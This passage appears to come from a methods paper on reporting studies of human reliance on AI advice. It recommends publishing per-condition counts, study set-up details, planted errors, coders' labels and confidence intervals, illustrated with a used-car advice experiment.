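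If privacy rules prevent this, a table of counts for each condition is the next best thing. A two-step study with yes-or-no answers needs eight counts, and a one-step study needs four. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* gives its four counts as percentages, along with the number of people and cars. From these, a reader can work out that the group with the full display followed right advice 557 times out of 720 and rejected wrong advice 85 times out of 240. These counts are enough to calculate the traditional rates, d′ and the effect of a different error rate, but not RAIR or RSR.

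Some information about the set-up is needed to interpret the counts:

| Information | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| How often the system was right in the study and is right in normal use | To judge whether the result would hold with a different error rate |
| Whether the errors were real, random or planted | To judge whether real errors would be harder to spot |
| What people knew about the system's accuracy, and whether they got feedback | To separate poor judgement from missing information |
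| How researchers paid people, and how long decisions took | To judge whether checking the advice was worth the effort |
| Each expert's label, where experts disagreed | To recalculate the scores under a different ground truth |
| Whom the researchers excluded, and why | To check whether the exclusions changed the result |

The paper on the used-car experiment reports most of these details. Participants received a fixed £2.50, got no feedback, and had to look at each car for at least 20 seconds. The researchers excluded 15 people, 12 for failing a comprehension test twice and 3 for not finishing.

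Researchers who study chatbots and agents need to publish more, because there is no single piece of advice to record. They should publish the conversations if participants consent or, if not, a list of the planted errors that shows which ones each person saw, kept and corrected. They should also publish their coding instructions and both coders' labels, so that others can regroup the actions.

Finally, every rate needs its numerator and denominator, and every claim of improvement needs a confidence interval for the change. If the claim is about discrimination between right and wrong advice, the interval should be for the change in discrimination. Separate tests for right and wrong advice do not provide that interval.
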